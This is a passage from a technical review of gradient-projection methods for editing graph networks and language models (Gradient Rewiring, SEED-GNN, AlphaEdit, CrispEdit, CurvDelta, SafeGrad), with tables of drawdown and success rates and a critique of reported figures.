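| Coauthor-CS | 3.30 | 4.54 | 2.01 | 5.01 | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Amazon Computers | 43.09 | 41.72 | 40.25 | 61.15 | 62.89 | 60.77 |
| Amazon Photo | 65.08 | 58.12 | 43.87 | 55.32 | 52.04 | 50.32 |
| Flickr | 37.25 | 33.64 | 28.10 | 31.88 | 28.31 | 10.59 |
| Reddit | 20.32 | 18.16 | 15.39 | 40.71 | 48.84 | 37.71 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 46.50 | 45.26 | 35.85 | 49.31 | 47.07 | 39.74 |
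| ogbn-products | 20.71 | 20.01 | 16.89 | 4.38 | 4.58 | 3.29 |

The errors are detectable because accuracy after a correction plus drawdown should equal accuracy before it. For GRE on the GCN and Amazon Computers, the paper reports an accuracy of 46.28% and a drawdown of 51.72, which add up to 98%. For each of the other results on that network, the sum is about 88%, so the drawdown is probably 41.72. Jiang and colleagues' conference slides also give 51.72.

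The GRE and GRE+ results for Reddit and ogbn-arxiv seem to be swapped. For the GCN, the figures under Reddit add up to 70% and those under ogbn-arxiv to 96%, but Liu and colleagues give its accuracy before correction as 95.5% on Reddit and 70.2% on ogbn-arxiv. If the results were printed in the right places, GRE would have more than doubled the GCN's drawdown on Reddit. The conference version prints the figures in the same places.

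The plain-descent figure for GraphSAGE on ogbn-arxiv also needs correcting. Both papers give a drawdown of 36.68, but Liu and colleagues report elsewhere that accuracy fell from 68.38% to 19.06%, a drop of about 49.3 points. The MLP's plain-descent results for Reddit and ogbn-arxiv appear to be swapped. Its accuracy probably fell by 2.69 points on Reddit and 7.73 on ogbn-arxiv, close to the 2.54 and 7.52 that Liu and colleagues measured.

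With these corrections, GRE+ did less damage than plain descent in all 16 comparisons, and GRE did less in 12. With the figures as printed, the counts are 14 and nine. But much of the damage remains. On Amazon Photo, the GCN's accuracy fell from 94% to 50% even with GRE+. Jiang and colleagues call the change in drawdown from 65.08 to 43.87 a 43.9% improvement, but it is a 32.6% reduction. GRE+'s best result on Flickr, 10.59 points for GraphSAGE, is partly due to the 18% of corrections that failed.

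Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Most of the plain-descent results match those in Liu and colleagues' earlier paper down to the standard deviations, so Jiang and colleagues probably copied them instead of correcting the same 50 nodes with each method. For the GCN on Amazon Photo, the plain-descent mean has a standard error of about 2.8 points. GRE+'s lead of 21 points is far too large to be chance, but GRE's lead of 7 points is only about twice its standard error. GRE+'s lead of 2.8 points on Amazon Computers could also be chance.

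### Results for MLPs and EGNN

Projection often made corrections to an ordinary MLP more harmful. On Amazon Computers, drawdown rose from 6.78 points with plain descent to 18.79 with GRE and 18.73 with GRE+. On Amazon Photo, it rose from 6.81 to 16.44 and 11.74. The sign error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GRE+ did almost as badly as GRE on Amazon Computers and its printed algorithm has the correct sign. (The MLP results for GRE and GRE+ on ogbn-products are identical to the GCN's, standard deviations included, and look like a copying error.)

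Combining GRE with EGNN, which confines corrections to a small attached MLP, gave a higher drawdown than EGNN alone in 14 of 16 comparisons, although Jiang and colleagues write that GRE "occasionally underperforms". Combining GRE+ with EGNN gave a lower drawdown than EGNN alone in all 16. For the GCN on Amazon Photo, EGNN alone had a drawdown of 0.76 points and a success rate of 77%, compared with 5.99 points and 86% when combined with GRE, and −0.21 points and 100% with GRE+.

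Projection makes each step less effective at changing the corrected answer, so it does not explain the higher success rates. Other settings must have differed, such as the size or number of steps. For GRE+, Jiang and colleagues also had more settings to choose from, since they searched over both λ and the number of groups. With one group, GRE+ is the same as GRE with the correct sign.

Several of the negative drawdowns, which imply that a correction improved test accuracy, are too small to mean much. In many cases, the printed accuracy and its drawdown add up to a whole number, such as 94.00% or 96.00%. This suggests that Jiang and colleagues rounded the accuracy before correction to the nearest percentage point. If so, an apparent gain of 0.07 or 0.24 points could be a small loss.

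### Batches and sequences of corrections

Jiang and colleagues also corrected several nodes at once. For the GCN on Cora, GRE+ lowered the drawdown from 7.28 points to 2.60 and raised the success rate of corrections from 77% to 97%. On Amazon Photo, it lowered the drawdown from 49.64 points to 36.13, but only half of the corrections succeeded, about the same as with plain descent. GRE corrected just 34% of the nodes there.

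Sequential editing was harder than correcting a single node. GRE and GRE+ both did better than plain descent, but GRE+'s drawdown for the GCN on Amazon Photo grew from 43.87 points after one correction to as much as 65 during a sequence. GRE+ also lost its advantage over GRE. With EGNN attached, both methods lost almost no accuracy over 50 sequential corrections on Coauthor-CS, while plain descent lost more than 7 points.

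### Time and memory

GRE takes about as long as plain descent. For the GCN on Flickr, one correction took 67 milliseconds with plain descent, 64 with GRE and 155 with GRE+ using five groups. On ogbn-products, which has 2.4 million nodes, the same three methods took 2.37, 2.40 and 2.59 seconds, so the solver added relatively little time.

Peak memory on ogbn-products rose from 14.7 gigabytes with plain descent to 17.3 with either form of rewiring. Most of the increase probably comes from computing the training gradient. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the stored gradient and the solver, but the network has only about 130,000 weights, so a stored gradient takes about half a megabyte, and GRE does not need a solver. Using five groups instead of GRE added less than 3 megabytes. Stored gradients would take up much memory only in a far larger model.

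### Why a stored gradient protects so little

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the stored gradient can become inaccurate over a long series of corrections. It can also fail during a single correction. In the earlier example, where the retained loss started at a minimum, GEM's first step raised that loss by 0.045, and GEM then blocked further movement along the first parameter. GRE takes the same first step, but its stored gradient stays at zero, so if g_c does not change, a second step brings the total increase in retained loss to 0.18 and a third brings it to 0.405.

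A stored gradient that is only close to zero makes the protection erratic. If it is (0.01, 0), GRE blocks all movement along the first parameter, which protects the retained data in this example. If it is (−0.01, 0), GRE finds no conflict and allows the same movement at every step. Stopping training at a slightly different point could change which of these happens.

Kwapong found that curvature predicted forgetting better than slope in well-trained networks, which suggests that this problem is common. GRE's constraint also covers very little of the parameter space. The GCN for Amazon Photo has about 24,000 weights, and GRE protects one direction in that space, while GRE+ protects at most five.

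The training nodes may also poorly represent what happens on the full graph. GRE computes its stored gradient on the subgraph of training nodes, which omits their links to all other nodes. If Amazon Photo has 160 training nodes out of 7,487, a typical training node keeps only about 2% of its links. The constraint then protects predictions made with hardly any message passing, but the drawdown figures come from the whole graph, where a correction can spread much further.

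The optimiser can also undo some of the projection. Jiang and colleagues do not name the optimiser they pass g̃ to, but Liu and colleagues use Adam for EGNN's corrections. Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, and its first step moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by about the same distance. Suppose g_r is (2, 1) and the correction gradient is (−3, 4). Projection turns the correction gradient into (−2.2, 4.4), which is orthogonal to g_r. Adam's first step is then proportional to (1, −1), which raises the retained loss to first order because that loss is twice as steep along the first parameter as along the second.

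Adam would also largely cancel the factor 1/(1 + λ), which could explain why drawdown stayed fairly stable on most datasets as λ ranged from 0 to 50. Drawdown could also stay stable under plain descent, where the factor shortens each step, because GRE checks every step against the same stored gradient, so shorter steps add no new information about the retained loss. Smaller steps helped GEM because it checked for conflict more often along the way.

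Recomputing g_r during the correction would keep it from going stale, but would require more computation and continued access to training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the current gradient from a few important training nodes. This would bring GRE closer to A-GEM, but it would still only prevent further damage, not repair the damage from earlier steps.

### Replaying training nodes during the correction

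Adding training nodes to the correction itself has worked much better. In *GNNs Also Deserve Editing, and They Need It More Than Once*, Zhong, Le and colleagues (2024) argue that message passing makes graph networks sensitive to corrections, but that most of the damage comes from overfitting to the corrected node. They tested this by adding 100 random training nodes to the batch for each correction, a form of replay. The table gives the average drawdown over a sequence of 50 corrections.

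| Network and dataset | Corrected node alone | With 100 training nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Amazon Computers | 63.9 | 4.7 |
| GCN with EGNN's attached MLP, Amazon Computers | 22.6 | −0.6 |
| GraphSAGE, ogbn-arxiv | 59.3 | 7.8 |
| GraphSAGE with EGNN's attached MLP, ogbn-arxiv | 17.8 | 1.4 |

The improvement in the ordinary GCN is the most informative result here because message passing still spreads the effect of a correction through the graph's links. The result shows that this spread need not cause heavy damage. Unlike GRE, replay can also move the weights back after a harmful step.

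Zhong and colleagues also measured how the damage varied with distance from the corrected node. In a GCN on Cora, accuracy dropped from 73.4% to 54.8% among nodes one link away and from 80.3% to 72.9% among nodes three links away. On Amazon Photo, a denser graph, it dropped from 73.2% and 82.7%, respectively, to about 28% at both distances. Protecting only the immediate neighbours would therefore miss much of the damage on Amazon Photo.

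The full method, SEED-GNN, keeps EGNN's attached MLP and trains it on a larger batch. The batch contains the node being corrected, every previously corrected node and 100 training nodes, up to 25 of which are neighbours of the node being corrected. Including the earlier corrections stops later ones from overwriting them. The next table shows the state of a GCN on Amazon Photo after 50 corrections.

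| Method | Drawdown | Corrected nodes still right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.6 | 36% |
| EGNN | 11.2 | 38% |
| SEED-GNN | 1.1 | 100% |

In a separate experiment on the same dataset and type of network, but without the attached MLP, GRE+ had a drawdown of up to 65 points. Jiang and colleagues cite SEED-GNN but do not compare it with GRE, so the size of the difference under equal conditions is unknown. One practical advantage of GRE is that an engineer can delete the training data after storing the gradient.

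### Repairing a graph network without a correction gradient

Graph unlearning poses a related problem, since removing the influence of particular nodes or links can also harm the network's performance on the remaining data. *Erase Then Rectify* first masks some parameters, then estimates the gradient on the remaining data and uses it to help repair the damage. GRE uses the retained gradient only to restrict the correction.

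Another approach leaves the trained network's weights alone and adjusts how it turns information from neighbours into a prediction. Tomeh and Attali (2026), in *Local Evidence and Geometric Readout Repair in Trained GNNs*, tested two such repairs on eight datasets and eight types of graph network. Changing the weights given to neighbours' messages raised average accuracy from 62.6% to 63.8%. Using the set of messages to shift the logits directly raised it to 65.3%. Shifting the logits using only the node's own information raised it to 64.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on the neighbours' messages. EGNN's attached MLP also adds a shift based only on the node's own features, but Tomeh and Attali trained their repairs to improve overall accuracy, not to fix a chosen node.

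## Thousands of corrections in a language model with AlphaEdit and CrispEdit

Gradient Rewiring protects at most a handful of directions, which it takes from the retained gradients. AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, two editors for language models, protect far more directions. AlphaEdit chooses them using the inputs that a layer receives, and CrispEdit uses the curvature of the retained loss.

### Damage that the inner product misses

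Suppose the retained loss is at its minimum, with a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second. Moving the parameters by (a, b) then raises it by

½ (10a² + 0.1b²)

The retained gradient is zero, so its inner product with g_c = (−3, 4) is zero, and GEM, A-GEM and Gradient Rewiring would allow the full step. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step is (0.3, −0.4), and the retained loss rises by ½ (0.9 + 0.016) = 0.458. Nearly all of the rise comes from the first parameter, although the second changes more.

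If the update doesn't change the first parameter, the rise is only 0.008, but the estimated progress on the corrected example falls from 2.5 to 1.6.

After the full step, the retained gradient is (3, −0.04), and its inner product with g_c is −9.16. A method that recomputes the gradient here would detect a strong conflict, but only after the step has done the damage.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models, arguing that curvature often accounts for most of the forgetting once a model is close to a local optimum on the abilities it should keep. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes an attempt to lower the curvature before fine-tuning begins. CrispEdit instead works with the existing curvature, steering the update away from directions where it is high.

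### AlphaEdit's closed-form update

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats one weight matrix W in a language model's MLP layers as a memory. The matrix's input for a phrase such as "The latest Olympic Game was held in" is a key k, and its output Wk is a value from which later layers produce the answer, "Paris". To correct a fact, the editor finds a value that would produce the new answer, then changes W so that the key retrieves that value.

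To protect other facts, Fang and colleagues collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. They then find a projection P with PK₀ = 0 and allow only updates of the form ΔP. These leave every stored key's value unchanged, by the same argument as for Gradient Projection Memory. AlphaEdit takes no gradient steps on W. It minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔP K_p‖²

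K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and target values for the new corrections, and K_p holds the keys of earlier ones. The first term installs the new answers, the second keeps the update small and the third protects earlier corrections. The solution is

ΔP = R K₁ᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K₁ K₁ᵀ P + I)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − W K₁

For a single key k with no earlier corrections, this moves the output towards its target by the fraction

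‖Pk‖² / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

In the two-input layer used earlier, the retained input was (1, 1) and the input to be corrected was (3, 1), so Pk is (1, −1) and the fraction is 2/3. The output for the corrected input moves from (3, 2) to about (2.33, 3.33), which is close enough to the target of (2, 4) for the second answer to score higher. The retained output does not change. If a key lies almost entirely in the span of the protected keys, Pk is short and the correction changes the output very little.

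Fang and colleagues made 2,000 corrections to Llama 3 8B from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, such as a new capital for France. AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, which has no projection. But AlphaEdit also lowered the model's score from 89.5% to 67.9% on questions about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same.

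### Leakage from an approximate null space

With so many stored keys, usually only a zero update satisfies the condition exactly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01 as zero, so each correction slightly changes the protected values. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires an exact null space.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured this leakage as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where V₀ holds the original values. Across 2,000 single corrections to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. MEMIT penalises changes to the stored values, but AlphaEdit drops this penalty because the projection should make it unnecessary. BetaEdit restores the penalty and periodically recomputes P so that it also covers earlier corrections.

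The table gives the percentage of CounterFact corrections for which Llama 3 8B ranked the new answer first, after corrections made one at a time. All three methods penalise interference with earlier corrections.

| Method | 300 corrections | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |

BetaEdit works well only if different corrections have different keys. In these experiments, each key came from the subject of the sentence. When Liu and colleagues took it from the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", protecting earlier corrections helped much less. With last-word keys, success on Llama 3 after 300 corrections was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% with subject keys, and the model had broken down by 2,000 corrections.

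Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, matched the original editing scores after 2,000 corrections in batches of 100. After 5,000, all four models they tested scored between 48% and 50% on CounterFact. This measure compares the probabilities of two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-J recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 corrections, but they could not tell whether the recovery was genuine.

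They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 corrections, when the probability-based scores were still excellent. A fault in the released code may partly explain the incoherence. On Gemma 2, AlphaEdit got fewer than 1% of the answers right on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this model's extra normalisation step, which rescales the MLP's output, breaks the method's assumptions.

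### CrispEdit's constraint

Ikram and colleagues begin with the trade-off itself:

minimise L_c(θ) subject to D(θ, θ₀) ≤ ε

L_c is the loss on the corrected examples, D measures how much the model has changed on the retained data relative to its original parameters θ₀, and ε is a small tolerance. If D is the rise in retained loss, it includes a slope term unless the model starts at a minimum of that loss.

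CrispEdit removes the slope term by using a Bregman divergence for D. For a retained example whose logits change from z₀ to z, this is

ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀) · (z − z₀)

where ℓ is the example's loss. The formula subtracts the change that the slope at z₀ predicts, so the divergence is flat there even if the loss is not.

For the usual loss, this equals the KL divergence between the original and new probabilities, which MEND also uses to protect unrelated answers. The right answer cancels out of the formula. If the right answer's probability rises from 60% to 70% on a question with two possible answers, the loss falls, but the divergence rises from zero to about 0.02. CrispEdit therefore protects the model's existing answers, including its mistakes. It also shares MEND's weakness on near-ties.

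Expanding the divergence around θ₀ gives

D ≈ ½ Δᵀ G Δ, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀ S(x) J(x)

As before, J(x) holds the logit gradients and S(x) depends only on the predicted probabilities. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which only approximates the Hessian of the retained loss but is exactly the Hessian of this divergence at θ₀, whether or not the model has converged.

CrispEdit then finds the steepest directions of G that together account for a share γ of the total curvature and removes them from every correction gradient. In the two-parameter example, the first parameter accounts for 10/10.1, or 99%, of the curvature, so with γ set to 0.9, only the second parameter can change.

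Moving the weights in a direction where G has no curvature leaves the probabilities for every retained example unchanged to first order. This method therefore avoids the cancellation that makes averaged gradients fail, as Orthogonal Gradient Descent does. With a threshold such as 0.9, the remaining directions have some curvature, so the protection is only approximate.

### Two small matrices in place of one huge one

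One of the matrices that CrispEdit changes in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or about 59 million weights. Its part of G would have 3.4 quadrillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes the calculation feasible by using the rank-one form of a layer's gradient, δxᵀ. It averages the parts from the input x and the output gradient δ separately:

A = average of x xᵀ, B = average of δ δᵀ, G ≈ A ⊗ B

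The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by the whole of B. A and B together have about 222 million entries. The approximation ignores interactions between layers and any relationship between x and δ.

The eigenvectors of A are input directions, and those of B are output directions. The curvature for a weight change that links one to the other is simply the product of their eigenvalues. Suppose that a layer has input eigenvalues of 10 and 1 and output eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01:

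| | Input direction 1 (10) | Input direction 2 (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output direction 1 (1) | 10 | 1 |
| Output direction 2 (0.01) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The total is 11.11. With γ = 0.9, CrispEdit removes only the entry of 10, and with γ = 0.99 it removes the whole first row. It never has to build the full projection matrix. For a weight gradient Q, it computes

Q̃ = U_B ((U_Bᵀ Q U_A) ⊙ M) U_Aᵀ

U_A and U_B hold the eigenvectors of A and B. The innermost matrix multiplications rotate Q into these directions, and ⊙ multiplies the result entry by entry by a mask M, which is 0 for the steep entries and 1 for the rest. The outer matrices then rotate the result back.

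### Why AlphaEdit permits fewer updates

Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every update that AlphaEdit's exact condition permits lies in the null space of G. If ΔW x = 0 for every retained input, the layer's outputs on those inputs stay the same, and so do the model's. J(x)Δ is then zero for every retained example, so GΔ is also zero.

The reverse is not always true, because a layer's output can change without affecting later layers. In the table above, a method that protects the first input direction blocks the whole first column, including the entry of 0.1. CrispEdit can use that entry because the model is insensitive to the second output direction.

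Ikram and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit is too restrictive and therefore has a worse trade-off, but the proof concerns exact null spaces, and both methods use approximate ones. In their tests, AlphaEdit did more damage than CrispEdit, although a stricter constraint should do less. They explain that AlphaEdit has to loosen its cut-off so far to make room for corrections that its null space becomes a poor approximation. The proof therefore doesn't predict which method will do less damage in practice.

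Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting*, give another reason why protecting inputs is too strict. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, and small changes to its weights then have no effect. In the language model OPT-1.3b, units were inactive in this way for 96% of token-unit pairs. They therefore protect each unit only on the tokens that activate it.

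They compared their method with Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method that restricts gradient training to an approximate null space of each layer's inputs. With the same number of protected directions per unit, their method forgot less on OPT-1.3b at all six sizes they tried, by a factor of 1.1 to 4.3. On OPT-6.7b, the two methods forgot about equally, but theirs learned more. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use smooth activation functions that are rarely exactly zero, so this approach does not directly apply to them.

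### Testing the curvature on a small network

To check the approximations, Ikram and colleagues used LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained it to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on photographs of clothing while projecting the gradient in one of five ways. They recomputed the protected directions whenever the parameters changed by more than 25%, and varied γ to trace the trade-off between accuracy on digits and accuracy on clothing.

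For a given accuracy on clothing, projection based on the exact Hessian best preserved accuracy on the digits. The Gauss–Newton matrix came close, and K-FAC and a refined version of K-FAC did reasonably well. Adam-NSCL's input-based projection did clearly worse. These results support basing the projection on curvature instead of inputs, but the network learned a whole new dataset, which is a much larger change than a correction.

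### Three thousand corrections to Llama 3

Ikram and colleagues then made 3,000 corrections to Llama-3-8B-Instruct from each of three datasets. CrispEdit changed one matrix in each of five layers and estimated the matrices' curvature from Wikipedia text. The edited model wrote its answers freely, and another language model judged them. In the table, "in context" means a request to answer came before the question, and "no context" means the model received only the question. The last two columns give scores on following instructions (IFEval) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). All figures are percentages for the ZsRE corrections.

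| Method | Corrected, in context | Corrected, no context | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 29.6 | 39.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 71.1 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 74.0 |

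The comparison with plain fine-tuning is the most informative, because Ikram and colleagues treat plain fine-tuning as CrispEdit without the projection. Adding the projection raised the success rate by 34 points and prevented a 23-point loss in mathematics. CrispEdit took about four minutes, compared with more than seven hours for AlphaEdit.

The small differences in mathematics scores could easily be noise, because each ability test used 200 questions and a score near 75% therefore has a standard error of about three points. CrispEdit did not measurably improve the model's mathematics, or preserve it better than fine-tuning one layer did.

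The other two datasets show more of AlphaEdit's strengths.

| Method | CounterFact, in context | CounterFact, no context | GSM8K | WikiBigEdit, in context | WikiBigEdit, no context | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 37.5 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 61.1 | 10.9 | 74.0 | 50.4 | 16.7 | 73.5 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 28.4 | 74.0 |
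| CrispEdit, sequential | 66.5 | 39.1 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 40.8 | 73.0 |

Without context, AlphaEdit leads CrispEdit by 12 points on CounterFact and by more than 45 on WikiBigEdit. This is a weakness in CrispEdit, because users will not always put a request to answer in front of a question. But AlphaEdit also greatly reduced the model's mathematics score, by between 15 and 36 points across the two datasets.

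CrispEdit's settings may also have helped it. Ikram and colleagues report results for seven values of γ, and the ZsRE result used the one with the highest success rate in context, γ = 0.7. With γ = 0.9, which they used for the other two datasets, the rate was 71.2%, barely above the rates for AlphaEdit and fine-tuning one layer. They ran the competing methods with their developers' published settings.

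On the much smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, CrispEdit's protection was weaker. After the ZsRE corrections, the mathematics score stayed at about 58%, but the instruction-following score fell from 48.3% to 32.8%. Fine-tuning one layer lowered that score only to 42.0%. It also corrected more WikiBigEdit answers in context than CrispEdit did, 76.8% against 62.9%.

### How scoring changes the ranking

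Earlier papers often measured success by teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct beginning of the answer and the model predicts only the next token. On ZsRE, plain fine-tuning and CrispEdit both scored 99.1% by this measure, Adam-NSCL scored 98.8% and AlphaEdit scored 86.7%. When the model had to write the whole answer, AlphaEdit scored much higher than plain fine-tuning and Adam-NSCL.

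*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every method it tested scored lower with free generation than with teacher forcing, and that the weaker methods had the largest drops. A wrong token normally affects everything the model writes after it, but teacher forcing replaces each wrong token with the right one. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a main measure for this reason.

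Two of Ikram and colleagues' sample answers show another problem. After plain fine-tuning to correct a bird's status to "endangered species", the model gave the right phrase but kept repeating it instead of stopping. Teacher forcing would count this as a success because it checks only the tokens in the target answer, but the judge had instructions to reject repeated content. When a model writes freely, the edit success rate therefore partly measures how much of its general ability has survived, so a method that protects retained behaviour can also score higher on the corrections.

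### Fine-tuning one well-chosen layer

The one-layer method in these comparisons comes from Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They argue that plain fine-tuning looked weak in earlier work because researchers trained on each correction until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next without revisiting earlier ones. Ordinary training cycles through all the examples repeatedly.

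In a test with 1,000 ZsRE corrections to Llama 3 8B, cycling through the corrections one example at a time raised the success rate from 75.3% to 99.7% and the average general ability score from 28.3% to 39.3%. The baseline also trained on one example at a time. Averaging the gradients of several corrections at each step then preserved much more general ability, without needing projection or retained data.

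Yang and colleagues next fine-tuned each of 160 parts of the model separately. Almost any part could learn the corrections, but changing small parts of the later layers did the least damage. For Llama 3 8B they chose a single matrix in layer 22, one of the five matrices that CrispEdit also changes. They report that the method preserved general abilities even after 100,000 corrections.

Ikram and colleagues also found that fine-tuning one layer preserved general abilities after 10,000 ZsRE corrections, with a mathematics score of 73.0%. But its success rate in context fell to 53.5%, compared with 77.4% for CrispEdit. They attribute this to the layer's limited capacity. AlphaEdit's success rate had fallen to 0.3% by then, and it gave no correct answers in mathematics. Adam-NSCL's success rate was 1.2%.

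### Corrections that arrive over time

The main CrispEdit results come from training on all 3,000 corrections together. Users often report errors over months, so Ikram and colleagues also tested a sequential version that makes 100 corrections at a time. After each group, it computes A and B for the new corrections and blends them into running averages. It uses these averages to keep later updates out of directions that matter to earlier corrections, so the engineer doesn't need to keep the earlier examples.

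Sequential CrispEdit is the fairer comparison with AlphaEdit, which also made its corrections in sequence. In context, the two score almost the same on ZsRE, and AlphaEdit leads by 8 points on CounterFact and 6 on WikiBigEdit. CrispEdit's advantage is that the model keeps its other abilities. On ZsRE, it is also about ten times as fast as AlphaEdit, though it takes ten times as long as making all the corrections together.

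Ikram and colleagues present the result as a challenge to Yang and colleagues' view that sequential training is unsuitable for editing. However, Ikram and colleagues train repeatedly on each group of 100 corrections in batches of 32, so their experiment doesn't test the one-at-a-time procedure that Yang and colleagues criticised.

### How much retained data the projection needs

Estimating the curvature takes surprisingly little text. The table gives results for 3,000 ZsRE corrections with γ = 0.9.

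| Wikipedia samples | Corrected, in context | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (no projection) | 46.8% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 57.5% |
| 50 | 69.8% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| 10,000 | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| 100,000 | 69.9% | 72.0% |

One hundred samples protected mathematical ability as well as 100,000 did. Each sample is a text with many tokens, each with its own input and gradient, so 100 samples contain far more information than 100 stored photographs would. This does not show that 100 texts cover everything a model knows, because the ability tests measure broad skills, and an obscure fact missing from the sample could change without affecting the scores.

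*LOKI* (2026) describes an editor that uses no retained text. Like OSFT, it takes the protected directions from the model's weights. In Llama 3 8B, its null space was closer to AlphaEdit's than a random set of directions was, which suggests that the weights contain some of the same information as the retained text.

CrispEdit is more sensitive to γ than to the number of samples. At γ = 0.5, the CounterFact corrections reduced the mathematics score from 73.5% to 43.5%, although Ikram and colleagues describe CrispEdit as reasonably robust even at that value. At 0.99, the mathematics score was preserved, but the success rate on ZsRE fell to 37.8% because too few directions remained for the corrections.

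### Keeping the whole update inside the safe directions

CrispEdit projects each gradient and then passes it to Adam. As with Gradient Rewiring, Adam can then turn a projected gradient back towards the protected directions. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, avoid this by projecting the total change in the weights instead:

ΔW = P_B Φ P_A

Adam can adjust the matrix Φ freely, but the two projections always remove the steepest output and input directions before the change reaches the model. In the table of four curvatures, CurvDelta with γ = 0.9 would keep only the entry of 0.01, while CrispEdit would keep three of the four. CurvDelta therefore loses some harmless directions, but it needs less memory and computation.

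To isolate Adam's effect, Xiao and colleagues also applied the same two projections to the gradients. When they trained a model to forget facts about invented authors, this worked less well than projecting the total change. Divergence on the retained data was also much lower with CurvDelta than with CrispEdit.

CurvDelta did not always preserve general knowledge better than CrispEdit. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, its average score on three tests of general knowledge fell from 24.2% to 23.4% with CrispEdit and 22.9% with CurvDelta, although the model learned more mathematics with CurvDelta. On Llama-2-7B, the knowledge score fell from 45.6% to 36.9% with CrispEdit and 41.8% with CurvDelta. With simple replay, the score was higher than with either method, at 42.5%, and the model learned slightly more mathematics. Each experiment used about 100,000 training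 examples, so the results do not show which method would be better for correcting a few thousand facts.

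## Gradient conflicts when language models are fine-tuned on whole datasets

Gradient conflicts also arise when a developer fine-tunes a language model on thousands of examples. Deadlock is less likely than when correcting a single answer, but the behaviour to protect is often broad, such as refusing dangerous requests, so the developer has to choose examples to represent it.

Several recent methods borrow from PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues designed for training one network on several tasks together (*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, 2020). When two tasks' gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other, whereas A-GEM projects only the new gradient. For example, PCGrad turns the gradients (−3, 4) and (1, 0) into (0, 4) and (0.64, 0.48), then adds them. Yu and colleagues expect conflict to be harmful when one gradient is also much longer than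 the other and the curvature is high. Conflict alone isn't harmful in their view, because a small step along the average gradient still lowers the average loss. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, a 2021 paper on a competing method, objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general.

### Protecting refusals with SafeGrad

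Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, assume that the company holds a small trusted set of harmful requests with safe responses. At every step, SafeGrad computes one gradient on a batch of the customer's data, g_user, and an alignment gradient on a batch from the trusted set, g_align. If the two conflict, it applies A-GEM's projection to g_user, which gives g′, and then adds the alignment gradient as a form of replay:

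g_final = g′ + ρ g_align

The weight ρ is usually 1. Without a conflict, g′ is simply g_user.

If g_user is (−3, 4) and g_align is (1, 0), the final gradient is (1, 4). At a learning rate of 0.1, the alignment loss falls by 0.1 and the customer's loss by 1.3. Adding the gradients without projection would give (−2, 4), which raises the alignment loss by 0.2 and lowers the customer's loss by 2.2. Hess and colleagues projected the combined gradient, so their projection took effect only when replay had failed to offset the conflict. SafeGrad projects g_user before adding g_align, so whenever the two conflict, the step lowers the alignment loss to first order.

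Yi and colleagues use the KL divergence from the frozen original model as the alignment loss, rather than the usual loss on the written refusals. They average it over the trusted requests, much as MEND does for unrelated inputs. The refusal loss depends only on the probabilities of the words in one written refusal, while the divergence also covers other words the original model might have used. With ten trusted examples, the model fine-tuned with SafeGrad gave unsafe answers to 4.6% of harmful requests using the divergence and 31.5% using the refusal loss.

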